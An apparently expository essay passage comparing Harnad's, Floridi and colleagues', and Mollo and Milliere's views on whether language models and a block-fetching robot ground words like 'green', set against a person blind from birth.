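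In *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, a reply to Floridi and colleagues, Harnad (2025) agrees that language models have no grounding. But he finds their experience arrow insufficient, because he thinks grounding requires the ability to act on things as well as receive input from them. A learner must first ground some words directly, by the trial and error that he and Cangelosi called toil, and can then ground others indirectly, from definitions. He estimates from studies of dictionaries that as few as 1,000 directly grounded words could be enough to define all the rest.

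On this account, a language model cannot learn even indirectly, because it has no grounded words to start from. Harnad calls its performance cheating, with "a superhuman database of crib notes". But he points out that the source of a definition does not have to be grounded. People learn words from dictionaries, which are not grounded. ChatGPT could therefore teach new words to a person, or to a robot that had grounded enough words of its own.

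Whether the block-fetching robot has begun to ground its words depends on which of Harnad's statements we apply. In *Vector Grounding?*, a reply to Mollo and Millière, Harnad (2023) writes that "apples" is directly grounded for him if he can recognise and manipulate apples. The robot can recognise and move green blocks, so "green" would seem to qualify. But Harnad also wants this ability across the whole range of things people can do, over a lifetime. He thinks a language model that was also an autonomous robot "would have a shot at it" if it came close to that scale. A robot that can only fetch blocks is very far from that scale.

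In his 2025 reply, Harnad also requires the robot to learn its basic categories by trial and error. This robot learned to recognise green from captioned pictures. In 1990, however, Harnad allowed some feature detectors to be innate, and it is hard to see why evolution may supply a detector for green but captioned pictures may not. He could answer that the ability to learn new categories by trial and error is what matters, whatever the robot started with. A researcher could test whether the robot has this ability by giving it a category that no caption names, such as blocks that slip out of its gripper, and seeing whether it learns from its own failures to tell those blocks from others.

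### People who learned their words from others

People also get most of their words from other people, including words for things nobody can show them. Trott, in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)*, quotes an estimate that a five-word utterance has a 73% chance of containing a word at least as abstract as "idea". People can learn even "green" entirely from others. Those blind from birth can talk sensibly about colours, and Harnad's explanation is that they ground what sighted people tell them in their own direct experience of other things.

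The table compares such a person with the robot. Only Harnad discusses blindness directly, so the other entries in the last column follow from what the authors say about learning from others.

| Standard | The robot's "green" | "Green" for a person blind from birth |
|---|---|---|
| Z condition, applied to both | Fails, because captions supplied the meaning | Fails, because other people supplied the meaning |
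| Mollo and Millière | Refers if training selected the robot's state for the information it carries | Refers, through what other people have said |
| Floridi and colleagues | Has only the meaning that people give it | Refers, through what other people have said and a shared practice of giving reasons |
| Harnad | Not grounded without a large base of directly grounded words | Grounded indirectly |

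Unlike the blind person, the robot can use the word to pick out the green block by its colour. Yet Harnad would say that the word has a meaning for the person but not for the robot, and so would Floridi and colleagues. Taddeo and Floridi avoided a similar awkwardness by not applying their condition to people.

That exemption needs a reason beyond the fact that the blind person is human. If the reason is that the person has grounded many other words by touching, hearing and doing things, then the robot's history with captions does not settle the question, and researchers can investigate how many of its words it has learned by acting. If the reason is that the person has conscious experience, fetching blocks could not show that a robot meets the standard, however many colours it got right.
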